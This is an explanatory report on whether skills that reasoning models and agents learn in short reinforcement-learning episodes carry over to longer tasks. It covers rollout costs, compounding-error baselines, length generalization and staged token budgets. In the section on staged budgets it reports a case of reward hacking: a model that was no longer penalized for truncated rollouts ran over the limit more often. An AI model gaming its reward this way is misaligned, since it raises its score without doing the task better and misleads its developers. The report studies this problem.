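# Generalization from short training episodes to longer tasks in reasoning models and agents

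## Episode length, task length and why the difference matters for cost

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since about 2024, the leading developers have further trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training adjusts it based on the results. Both reasoning models and agents rely on this method. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. An agent runs commands, edits files or searches the web, and reads the result before choosing its next action.

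Reasoning models and agents both learn from attempts of limited length, because developers cap how much a model may write or how many actions it may take per attempt. People then use the finished systems on work that runs past the cap, sometimes far past it. How much of the skill carries over is evidence of what these models have learned. It also matters for cost, because training on long attempts is expensive.

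### Reinforcement learning in outline

Training starts with a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a software bug with tests. The model attempts the problem several times, and the attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random. A complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or last action, is called a rollout, or episode. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes the usual setup, in which the model produces a group of G rollouts for one query. Each rollout is a series of turns in which the model thinks, acts and sees a result, and it earns a reward R of 1 or 0 depending on the final answer. This is an outcome reward, a score given once, at the end, for whether the result is correct.

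A common way to learn from these scores is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each rollout with its siblings. The comparison gives a number called the advantage:

A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the successful rollouts slightly more likely and those in the failures slightly less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

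### Why long rollouts are expensive and hard to learn from

Producing the rollouts takes most of the time in such training, because a model has to write new tokens in sequence, whereas it can process those of a finished text in parallel. *TAILROLL* (2026), which proposes a scheduler for this stage, found that rollouts took 50 to 76% of the time of a training step across its workloads. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that they can take 70% of the computing resources when the cap is 16,000 tokens, and that a single round for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically lasts 15 to 20 minutes.

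The speed of a rollout depends more on the speed of memory than on the speed of arithmetic. To write each token, the chip has to load the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, and that cache grows as the rollout gets longer. *DORA* (2026) concludes that developers therefore cannot speed up the longest rollouts by adding computing power.

Those longest rollouts also delay training. Most rollouts in a batch finish early, while a few run to many times the median length. *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that when generation and training alternate, most of the processors sit idle until the slowest rollout in the batch ends. In the workloads that *TAILROLL* measured, the machines generating rollouts were idle for 17 to 57% of the rollout time.

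The usual remedy is asynchronous training, in which the model learns from finished rollouts while others are still running. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes slow rollouts as a persistent bottleneck and says asynchronous training is now standard for nearly all of the company's reinforcement learning. Asynchronous training recovers much of the idle time, but it doesn't shorten the slow rollouts, and a rollout may now span several versions of the model because the weights are updated while it runs. Discarding slow rollouts is also unattractive, since *DORA* counts them among the richest in learning signal.

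Long rollouts are also hard to learn from, because thousands of decisions share a single score. Plain GRPO spreads one advantage evenly over all the turns of a rollout (*AgentOPSD*, 2026). If an agent finds a bug, repairs it correctly and then deletes a file the program needs, the tests fail, and training discourages the repair as much as the deletion. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism of outcome rewards in *TRACE*. They consider these rewards reliable for short reasoning but sparse and noisy once a rollout runs to tens or hundreds of tool calls.

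Success also becomes rarer as tasks lengthen, since small chances of error compound. At a success rate of 1%, all eight rollouts in a group fail about 92% of the time, and the developer has paid for eight long attempts that provide no training signal. Researchers have responded by scoring intermediate steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that researchers throughout the field add more frequent feedback during the task because a single verdict at the end becomes less informative as tasks lengthen.

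### Four lengths

So far this report has used "long" in several senses. The word can refer to at least four quantities, which differ greatly in practice.

Tokens written are those the model itself generates. When a reasoning model works on a mathematics problem, they make up nearly all of the episode. A token budget is the largest number of tokens a model may write in one rollout.

Tokens read matter much more for agents, because an agent normally rereads its entire history before each action. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 60,000 tokens long after 30 rounds, but the model has read about 930,000 tokens in total. This total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software issues and found that reading, not writing, drove the cost. They broke down the cost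 for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and rereading old text was its largest expense in every phase of the work, even though the provider charges far less for text it has already processed.

A task's horizon is the number of actions (commands, edits and other tool calls) or dependent steps that it requires. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from context length, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, because software around the model can summarize the history so that a long task fits in a short context. Task horizon also differs from the number of actions an agent takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long record may mean that the task was hard or only that the agent made many mistakes. In the paper's running example, an agent takes 98 actions in 22 minutes but changes things outside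 itself only twice, when it renames an account and when it sends a message to the wrong person.

The last of the four is the time a task takes a human. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, uses it for its "time horizon", the amount of human labor a model can replace with a 50% success rate. METR warns that this is not how long the AI works, since models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. Human time is also only weakly related to token use. Bai and colleagues compared experts' time estimates with the tokens that agents used and found a rank correlation of only 0.32 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). About 11% of the tasks rated at more than an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

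Figures for all four, or nearly all, are available for one large coding job. In May 2026, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the job's size as 535,496 lines and describes 11 days of nearly continuous work. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reports the token counts and a cost of about $165,000 at list prices.

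| Length | The Bun translation |
|---|---|
| Tokens written | 690 million |
| Tokens read | about 78 billion, of which 72 billion were cheap re-reads |
| Actions | 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes), so many more individual actions |
| Human time | a small team for a full year, by Sumner's estimate |

Claude read about 113 tokens for every one it wrote, but the job was spread over many episodes. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, at times with 64 copies of Claude working in parallel, and corrected the workflows when they went wrong. A project can be very large by all four measures even when each copy of the model does only a small part of it.

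Single runs can be long too. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

### Training length and test length

H_train is the largest length allowed in training, and H_test is the length allowed or needed in use. Both must be in the same unit, either tokens or actions, to be comparable. S(h, H) is the success rate at length h of a model whose training episodes were at most H long.

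For a reasoning model, the natural experiment is to keep the problems fixed and raise the token budget. Extrapolation means that the extra room helps:

S(H_test, H_train) > S(H_train, H_train), with H_test above H_train

For an agent, the tasks themselves usually get longer, so some loss of success is expected. The corresponding notion is horizon generalization, which is success on tasks that require more steps than any task seen in training. Neither notion fully settles the question of cost. A more useful measure for that is the gap between S(H_test, H_train) and S(H_test, H_test), the success of a model trained at the full length from the start. If the gap is small, training at the full length adds little success. The drawback is that measuring the gap means paying for the long training run.

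The gap between the two lengths can be wide. *FC-SWE* (2026) trained a small model (4 billion parameters) to repair software. Late in training, its attempts averaged 62 turns with tool calls and about 16,200 written tokens, and a limit cut off about one attempt in twenty. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 20 software projects that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The median number of steps there is 2,347, about 38 times the average number of turns in the small model's training attempts. The ratio of H_test to H_train would be lower, because H_train is the maximum length that training allows, not the average. The comparison is only an illustration, because the agents tested on *SWE-Marathon* are far larger models and may well have trained on longer episodes.

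### Effective horizon length

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) linked task length to computation in its estimate of what it would take to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could speed up economic growth tenfold. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how large such a model might be, and trends from existing systems to estimate how many data points a model of that size would need. The computation needed per data point depends on the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI's summary of the forecast defines as the amount of data required to determine whether a small change to the system improves or worsens its performance.

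Cotra measures effective horizon length in subjective time, roughly the time a person would need to go through the same experience. Other things equal, doubling it doubles the compute needed for training. It need not equal the length of the task. A model that handles customer service calls might need a few minutes of experience per data point, the length of a call, but Cotra expects much less, because much of the training goes into learning to produce sensible English, and the model gets feedback on that almost token by token. Learning a new field as efficiently as a person does could require a very long horizon. Cotra considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and calls this the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimate, which varies by about seven orders of magnitude as a result.

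With outcome rewards, success is visible only when a task ends, so each data point requires at least one full episode. A task a hundred times as long therefore makes each data point about a hundred times as expensive. This multiplier assumes that the model must train at the length at which it will later work. If skill learned in episodes of length H_train carries over to tasks of length H_test, the developer pays only for the shorter episodes.

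Cotra saw this possibility, and the report gives the example of a model that learns arithmetic on problems of increasing size. The model would probably learn to handle far larger numbers than any in its training, because the most natural way to do well on the small problems is to learn the rules. Where short-horizon skills transfer very well, Cotra adds, learning them takes up most of the total computation and the effective horizon length is short. Partial transfer would shrink the multiplier without removing it, since the model would still need some long episodes to learn what the short ones fail to teach. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later investigation of the same assumption, tentatively concluded that it cannot be used in practice to estimate computing needs, partly because horizon length is hard to measure and partly because curricula, which order the training from easier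 material to harder, save computation that the simple rule does not account for.

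## When a longer task is only more of the same

Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, but that alone doesn't show that a skill learned on short episodes failed to carry over. A model that performs the five-hundredth step as well as the fifth will still complete fewer long tasks than short ones, because a long task gives it more chances to make a mistake. Before attributing failures on long tasks to poor generalization, one has to estimate how many the extra steps would cause by themselves.

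### The baseline

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that p is the same at every step whatever happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting n steps right is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. Setting p^n equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length at which success falls to that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

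For a success rate of one half, this is ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Per-step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | about 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 99% |

When accuracy per step is high, the task length a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests understate progress. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single step, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

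Suppose an agent trained on 20-step tasks gets 99% of steps right, both on those tasks and on longer ones. It completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks, even though its skill at each step has transferred perfectly. An agent trained on 100-step tasks would also complete 37% of them if it had the same per-step accuracy. Longer training episodes would help only if they raised that accuracy.

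A completion rate that falls faster than p^n is better evidence of failed transfer, as is a per-step accuracy that drops once a task passes the training length. Completion rates can't establish that drop. Serval (2026) points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* that a constant error rate can produce the same declining curve of error-free runs as a rising one, so researchers have to score each step.

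### Where the baseline fits and where it doesn't

Long addition comes fairly close to the baseline. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. In many wrong answers, the model had wrongly carried a one, or failed to carry one, in a borderline column, where the digits sum to 9 or 10. These errors looked largely independent. If the chance of such an error in one borderline column was e, the chance of making none in n borderline columns was about (1 − e)^n.

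The other common error, in which the models sometimes shifted one number sideways before adding, did not follow the pattern. GPT-5, which processes digits in groups of three, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so it was sometimes more accurate on a longer sum than on a slightly shorter one.

Agents can do better or worse than the baseline predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 episodes by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the baseline predicts 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but the model completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to agents persisting in an error instead of recovering. However, the strict baseline already assumes that a single error fails the task, so persisting in the error cannot lower success further. Persistence explains the shortfall only if agents recover from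 some errors on short tasks and do so less often on long ones. The long tasks may also have been harder from the start, since early failures by another model, DeepSeek V3, rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last. But the first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. The later average therefore includes many steps taken after an error, and agents that had made no mistakes may not have become less accurate.

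METR's time-horizon data provide evidence for a gentler decline in success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained the results well. In February 2026 Ord withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a re-analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its parameter k is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6. If an agent completes half of the tasks of a given length, a constant failure rate implies 6% success on tasks four times as long, while a k of 0.6 implies about 20%.

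Such a curve can arise even if agents don't improve as they work. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the easy ones keep average success up on long tasks, even when each task has its own constant failure rate. Recovery from errors would also raise success above the baseline, but failed runs contain little of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, there was recorded evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover and go on to succeed. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model" but don't consider it an empirically confirmed law.

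A long task can also contain steps that no short task contains. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. It had to number each record, copy and add some values, and flag any record it had seen before. Across 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never lost count, but its error rate in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

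When records repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than early on. The extra errors came from missed duplicates that repeated after 150 or 300 steps, which can occur only late in a run, and from false alarms, which became more common as the list of past records grew. A test on a short ledger would not have revealed either problem.

### Errors that lead to more errors

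Sinha and colleagues removed planning and knowledge from the task to see whether carrying out a plan is hard in itself. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common words with numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total it started from was wrong, so an error carried over from an earlier turn was not counted again.

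The first experiment used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant per-step accuracy of 99%, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, contrary to the baseline's assumption of a constant p.

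Larger models lasted considerably longer, although the task required no extra knowledge. Taking a majority vote among many answers from a smaller model helped only slightly. The models were nearly perfect at lookup alone and at addition alone, but had difficulty keeping a running total while doing both.

Accuracy might fall because a growing conversation is hard to handle whatever it contains, or because the model's own mistakes in it cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the conversation history. When they made all earlier answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level in the smaller models, but it was almost perfect in three models with more than 200 billion parameters. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and more errors lowered it further. Increasing model size did not prevent this effect,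 which they call self-conditioning. A possible cause is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

Later work supports part of this. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models often repeat wrong answers already in the conversation, even when the experimenters picked those answers at random. In Serval's ledger, adding 10 to a single record number made Qwen3-8B carry the error forward in all 20 runs. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct value, the model returned to it within two steps. The model kept adding one correctly, so the ledger result shows that an old error can persist, but not that errors cause new ones.

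Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations, but their experiment doesn't decide between them. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the software deletes their earlier thinking from the history. Prompting the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on older ones. On long puzzles, *LEAD* (2026) found that isolating individual steps improved reliability more than cutting the context did.

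Thinking also let models complete more steps within one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six words. GPT-5 with thinking reached 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. Under the baseline formula, those lengths correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Their per-step accuracy differs by only about 0.04 percentage points, which a test of single steps would hardly detect.

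Both models date from 2025, but newer ones still lose accuracy as steps accumulate. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which a series of events has to unfold correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. The decline was much smaller when it ran in the coding tool Codex CLI, so the size of the decline depends partly on the software around the model.

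### Early work on length generalization

Sinha and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary the length of the problems used in training. Research on length generalization trains models on short problems and tests them on longer ones. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained Google's LaMDA models to tell whether a string of 10 to 21 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters were nearly perfect within that range but failed soon beyond it. They had apparently learned a shortcut based on the number of ones instead of a procedure that works through the bits. Training them to write out the steps didn't help, because on longer strings they made mistakes even in the early steps. A larger LaMDA model did much better when its prompt contained a few short worked examples. It extended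 their pattern to 20 steps, and after further training in this format, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant. This matches the baseline, whereas the abrupt rise in errors in the other models was a real failure of transfer.

Developers have since moved from prompting models to write out their reasoning to training them to do so with reinforcement learning. Xiao and Liu (2023), in *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills*, proved that written steps can carry over to problems of any length if a single step has only finitely many possible inputs, the model has learned all of them, and the inputs for the next step always lie within a bounded distance of each other in the text. Whether a problem meets the last condition can depend on how the model writes out its steps. The proof shows that a suitable step function exists, but not that training will find it, and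 it assumes that p is exactly 1.

Models can now also summarize their reasoning and continue from the summary. In the Sudoku experiments of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), each segment of reasoning stayed about as long as in training, while the total length varied by orders of magnitude. The paper describes this as significantly simpler than true length generalization, where it remains difficult to reliably reach lengths many times those seen in training.

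Results beyond the trained length still depend heavily on training settings. Anil and colleagues found that models trained on the same data could perform almost equally well within the trained range but very differently outside it. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that, under the usual training method, performance on longer contexts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. The suggested cause is overfitting to the training length. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, reduced the problem.

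### Accumulated difficulty and unstable composition

A model may fail beyond its training length because of accumulated difficulty, the baseline in which each part of the problem carries some risk of failure and these risks compound. Or it may fail because of unstable composition, where it can solve the parts separately but not in one go. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much each contributes.

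The task was to find the shortest path between two points on a grid map with some connections blocked. A small transformer first learned the layout of all the maps, including those reserved for testing, from 10 million random walks, which showed which moves were possible but not which paths were shortest. It then trained on shortest paths of up to 20 steps on one map. Given a start and an end, it wrote the moves directly as compass directions.

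The model succeeded more than 90% of the time on the other maps, where it had never seen a shortest path, when routes were within the trained lengths. Beyond 20 steps, its success rate fell sharply, and by nearly the same amount on the familiar map as on the new ones.

To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two halves, both within the training length, and gave the model the halves as separate problems. Success on the whole path then breaks down as follows:

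P(whole) = P(whole, given both halves) × P(both halves) + P(whole, but not both halves)

| Success rate | Paths of 20 to 30 steps | Paths of 30 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One half, alone | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves, each alone | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path, when both halves are solvable alone | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| Whole path, overall | 77.4% | 53.0% |

The model solves both halves about as often as the baseline predicts, since 92.0% squared is 84.6%. If a long path were only two short ones, the model would solve the whole path about as often as it solves both halves. The two rates are fairly close at 20 to 30 steps, but at 30 to 40 steps the rate for the whole path is almost 27 percentage points lower. If the rate in the third row had stayed at 81.1%, overall success on the longer paths would have been about 71%. Accumulated difficulty therefore accounts for roughly 7 of the 24 points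 lost between the two ranges, and unstable composition accounts for most of the rest.

The halves do have one advantage, because splitting the path supplies a midpoint that lies on a shortest route. A model facing the whole path has to find its own way there. Tong and colleagues also found that the model's internal state encodes the remaining distance to the destination. Training on shortest paths covered distances only up to 20, so the model had not learned to use that information when the destination was 35 steps away. This may be one source of the instability.

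Adding a few longer examples to the training data restored much of the lost performance. When examples of 32 and 34 steps made up about 1% of the data, success on 30-step paths rose to nearly 90%. Examples of 22 and 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and examples of 80 steps made performance worse. With the 32- and 34-step examples, the model was no longer extrapolating, because it had trained on paths longer than those in the test. But these examples increased the total length of the training data by only about 2.5%, since training paths averaged about 13 steps.

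Reinforcement learning on the original short paths did not help the model generalize to longer ones. With an outcome reward, training stayed stable for about 20 passes through the data, while ordinary training on worked examples began to overfit. But the resulting model never outperformed the best one trained on examples, and the two kinds of model failed in much the same ways. Because the reinforcement learning used only short paths, the experiment does not show what it could achieve with a few longer ones. Sampling ten paths at test time and keeping the shortest raised success overall, but success still fell steeply as paths got longer.

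These networks had eight layers and were trained from scratch on a single kind of problem. Agent experiments that vary the number of actions are closer to practical use. The networks also couldn't write out intermediate reasoning. A reasoning model could look for a midpoint, write it down and solve each half separately. If it could do that reliably and solved short paths as well as these networks did, its success rate at 30 to 40 steps would be close to 80% instead of 53%.

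## Chains of thought that lengthen in training, and token budgets raised in stages

Reinforcement learning can make a reasoning model's chains of thought much longer. The length of its training episodes depends on both how much the model has learned to write and the token limit the developer sets. Many developers start with a low limit and raise it in stages, because this uses less compute than allowing the full length throughout.

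### The growth of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from 2025, is the best-known case of reasoning that lengthened during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek started from a base model, which had learned to predict text, and skipped the usual step of training it on worked solutions. The prompt told the model to reason first and then answer. A program gave equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for marking off the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Neither reward depended on the reasoning's length or methods.

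*DeepSeek-R1* describes a training run of 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. During the run, the average rollout grew from hundreds of tokens into the thousands. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper's first version, from January 2025, reported a final accuracy of 71.0%.

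Accuracy improved most on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy at the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. At the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

DeepSeek capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, nearly four-fifths of the run, and at 65,536 tokens after that, which is a simple length curriculum. Length and accuracy jumped when the cap went up. Part of the jump may have required no new skill, since attempts that the lower cap would have cut off could now reach an answer.

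### Why longer attempts earn more reward

An outcome reward can lengthen reasoning indirectly, because longer attempts leave room for checks and second tries. Suppose half of a model's rollouts include a check, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Rollouts with a check then make up 60% of the successes but only 40% of the failures. Training therefore makes the model check its work more often and write more.

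Checking is especially useful on long problems. If a model with a per-step accuracy of 99% learns to catch and repair nine out of ten of its errors, its effective per-step accuracy rises to 99.9%, and under the p^n baseline its success rate on 100-step problems rises from 37% to 90%. The extra text lets the model solve longer problems even though its first attempt at each step is no more accurate.

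DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest the model is rechecking its work, including "mistake", "verify" and "retry". They appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training. This is weak evidence on its own, because the rollouts had also become several times longer, and longer text contains more of most words. The change in the use of "wait" is stronger evidence. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the token cap at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether rechecking made the reasoning longer or the higher cap encouraged rechecking.

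Some of the added text is not useful. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *FASTCURL*, examined the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. One problem gave the differences between five shoppers' amounts of money and asked how much one of them had. The model's answer ran to almost 75,000 characters. Song and colleagues found that when a problem had many conditions, the model often verified each one repeatedly.

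### How a loss formula can lengthen wrong answers

Some of the growth may come from the training formula instead. The usual version of GRPO divides each rollout's advantage by the rollout's length in tokens, so that a long rollout counts for no more in total than a short one. As a result, each token in a long rollout gets less weight. In the earlier example of a group with two successes and six failures, the weights would be:

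| Rollout | Advantage | Length in tokens | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1.73 | 1,000 | +0.00173 |
| Correct, long | +1.73 | 10,000 | +0.000173 |
| Wrong, short | −0.58 | 1,000 | −0.00058 |
| Wrong, long | −0.58 | 10,000 | −0.000058 |

When one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, training discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly. The resulting bias favors longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones. The overall effect depends on how often the model succeeds. On hard problems, where most attempts fail, the pressure towards long wrong answers can dominate.

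In 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops division by both response length and the standard deviation of the rewards. Penalties on wrong answers may also encourage longer exploration, even without the bias that dividing by length introduces. The e3 training recipe relies on this effect.

It is unclear how much the length bias contributed to the growth of R1-Zero's outputs. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each output as a whole and doesn't show a division by length, although the software may have included one. Two later projects that removed the division provide better evidence. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, averaged the loss over all tokens in a batch to reduce length bias, and so did Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*. In both projects, outputs still grew longer and more accurate once the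 token limit allowed it, so the bias may exaggerate the growth but can't be its only cause.

### How a staged budget works

DeepScaleR, a 2025 project that many others copied, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues later used. It raised the token budget from about 8,000 tokens (8K) to 16K and then 24K. According to Song and colleagues, the run took about 1,750 steps on some 40,000 mathematics problems and used 8 processors in the first stage, 16 in the second and 32 in the third. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%.

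The starting model already wrote long answers, and at first about 42% of them hit the 8K limit. Such a rollout contains no final answer, so it earns a reward of zero even if the reasoning was on course. Training then discourages it along with the genuine mistakes. He and colleagues show what this does to the objective. For any one problem,

expected reward = (share of rollouts that finish) × (accuracy of those that finish)

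A model's reward can rise either because it reasons better within the token limit or because it finishes more often. If 60% of rollouts finish and 70% of those are correct, the expected reward is 0.42. If 90% finish and 60% of those are correct, the expected reward rises to 0.54, even though a smaller share of the finished answers is correct.

He and colleagues observed this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model. At first, about 40% of its rollouts hit the 8K limit. During the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because far fewer rollouts hit the limit, while accuracy among the finished rollouts fell. Accuracy among finished rollouts began to improve only after that.

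He and colleagues tried leaving unfinished rollouts out of the training signal, since it may seem unfair to penalize a model for running out of room. In the stricter version, they also excluded these rollouts from the group average. Accuracy among finished answers rose, as intended, but more and more rollouts ran over the limit and overall accuracy declined. Running over no longer carried a penalty, and He and colleagues regard the result as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. When they tested the models with a 32K-token budget, which rarely cut anything off, those trained with and without the exclusion were equally accurate. They kept the ordinary penalty because it also made answers much shorter.

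Another option is to stop the model before it reaches the limit and make it answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by inserting a sentence to signal that time was up. They placed it at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens so that the model would adapt to different lengths. Replacing these interruptions with a penalty for long answers did not improve the results.

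Khatri and colleagues also found that training usually became unstable once 10 to 15% of rollouts were cut off at the token limit. This seems to conflict with the Skywork and DeepScaleR runs, which started with about 40% of rollouts cut off. The difference may be that this share fell quickly in the Skywork run as the model adapted, but tended to rise during the unstable runs. A rising share also leaves fewer usable rollouts in each batch.

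Projects differ in when they raise the limit. One team, He and colleagues, waited until accuracy stopped improving. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, raised the limit for its M1 model once the model's uncertainty about its own text had leveled off and the longest 1% of outputs were approaching the current limit. The second condition is useful because the hardest problems can already need more room while the average output is far below the limit.

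Developers often change the training problems when they raise the token limit. As a model improves, it solves more problems on every attempt, and these no longer provide a training signal, so He and colleagues removed them at the start of each stage. Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of problems mattered when they raised the limit to 24K. Starting from 62.2% on AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 63.3% when trained on all 49,000 problems and 65.9% when trained only on the 2,200 hardest, those it had solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts. Both runs had the same limit, so most of the improvement in the second came from the harder problems rather than the longer budget. It is therefore easy to attribute gains to a higher limit when they came from a change of problems.

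### Does starting short reduce final accuracy?

He et al. trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model with identical settings except for the token budget. One had 16K tokens from the start, while the other had 8K until step 540 and 16K after that. The staged model's outputs lengthened immediately after the switch, and it caught up with the other model within about 500 steps. Both ended at about 60% on AIME 2024, and the staged run took roughly 100 fewer hours over 1,000 training steps.

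The 8K stage made the model's reasoning more efficient. In the main Skywork run, which used the same starting model, He and colleagues tested the checkpoint from that stage with a 32K budget. It was about as accurate on AIME 2024 as the starting model, but its average answer had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, so more than half of the original reasoning was evidently unnecessary. In the later stages, both length and accuracy increased again, and the finished model scored 69.8%.

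Chen and colleagues found a larger benefit. They also started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning by imitation. With an 8K-token limit, its accuracy first dropped below the starting level and took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. Within 500 steps of raising the limit to 16K, the average response length rose from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%, after which both leveled off. Raising the limit to 24K and then 32K had similar effects.

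Even after the increase, the average length was below the old limit of 8K tokens. The higher limit therefore mattered mainly for a minority of long attempts, probably on the harder problems, that could not have earned a reward under the old limit.

Chen and colleagues then compared three token-budget schedules on the same data, measuring accuracy against processor hours. One went from 8K to 16K to 24K, another from 16K to 24K, and the third stayed at 24K throughout. The schedule starting at 16K led early, but the one starting at 8K overtook it during the 16K stage and stayed ahead. Training at 24K from the start took much longer and produced little improvement. The 8K stage may have helped by removing wasteful habits that would otherwise use up the longer budget. The test covered only one model and one data set, and the 24K run might have improved with more time.

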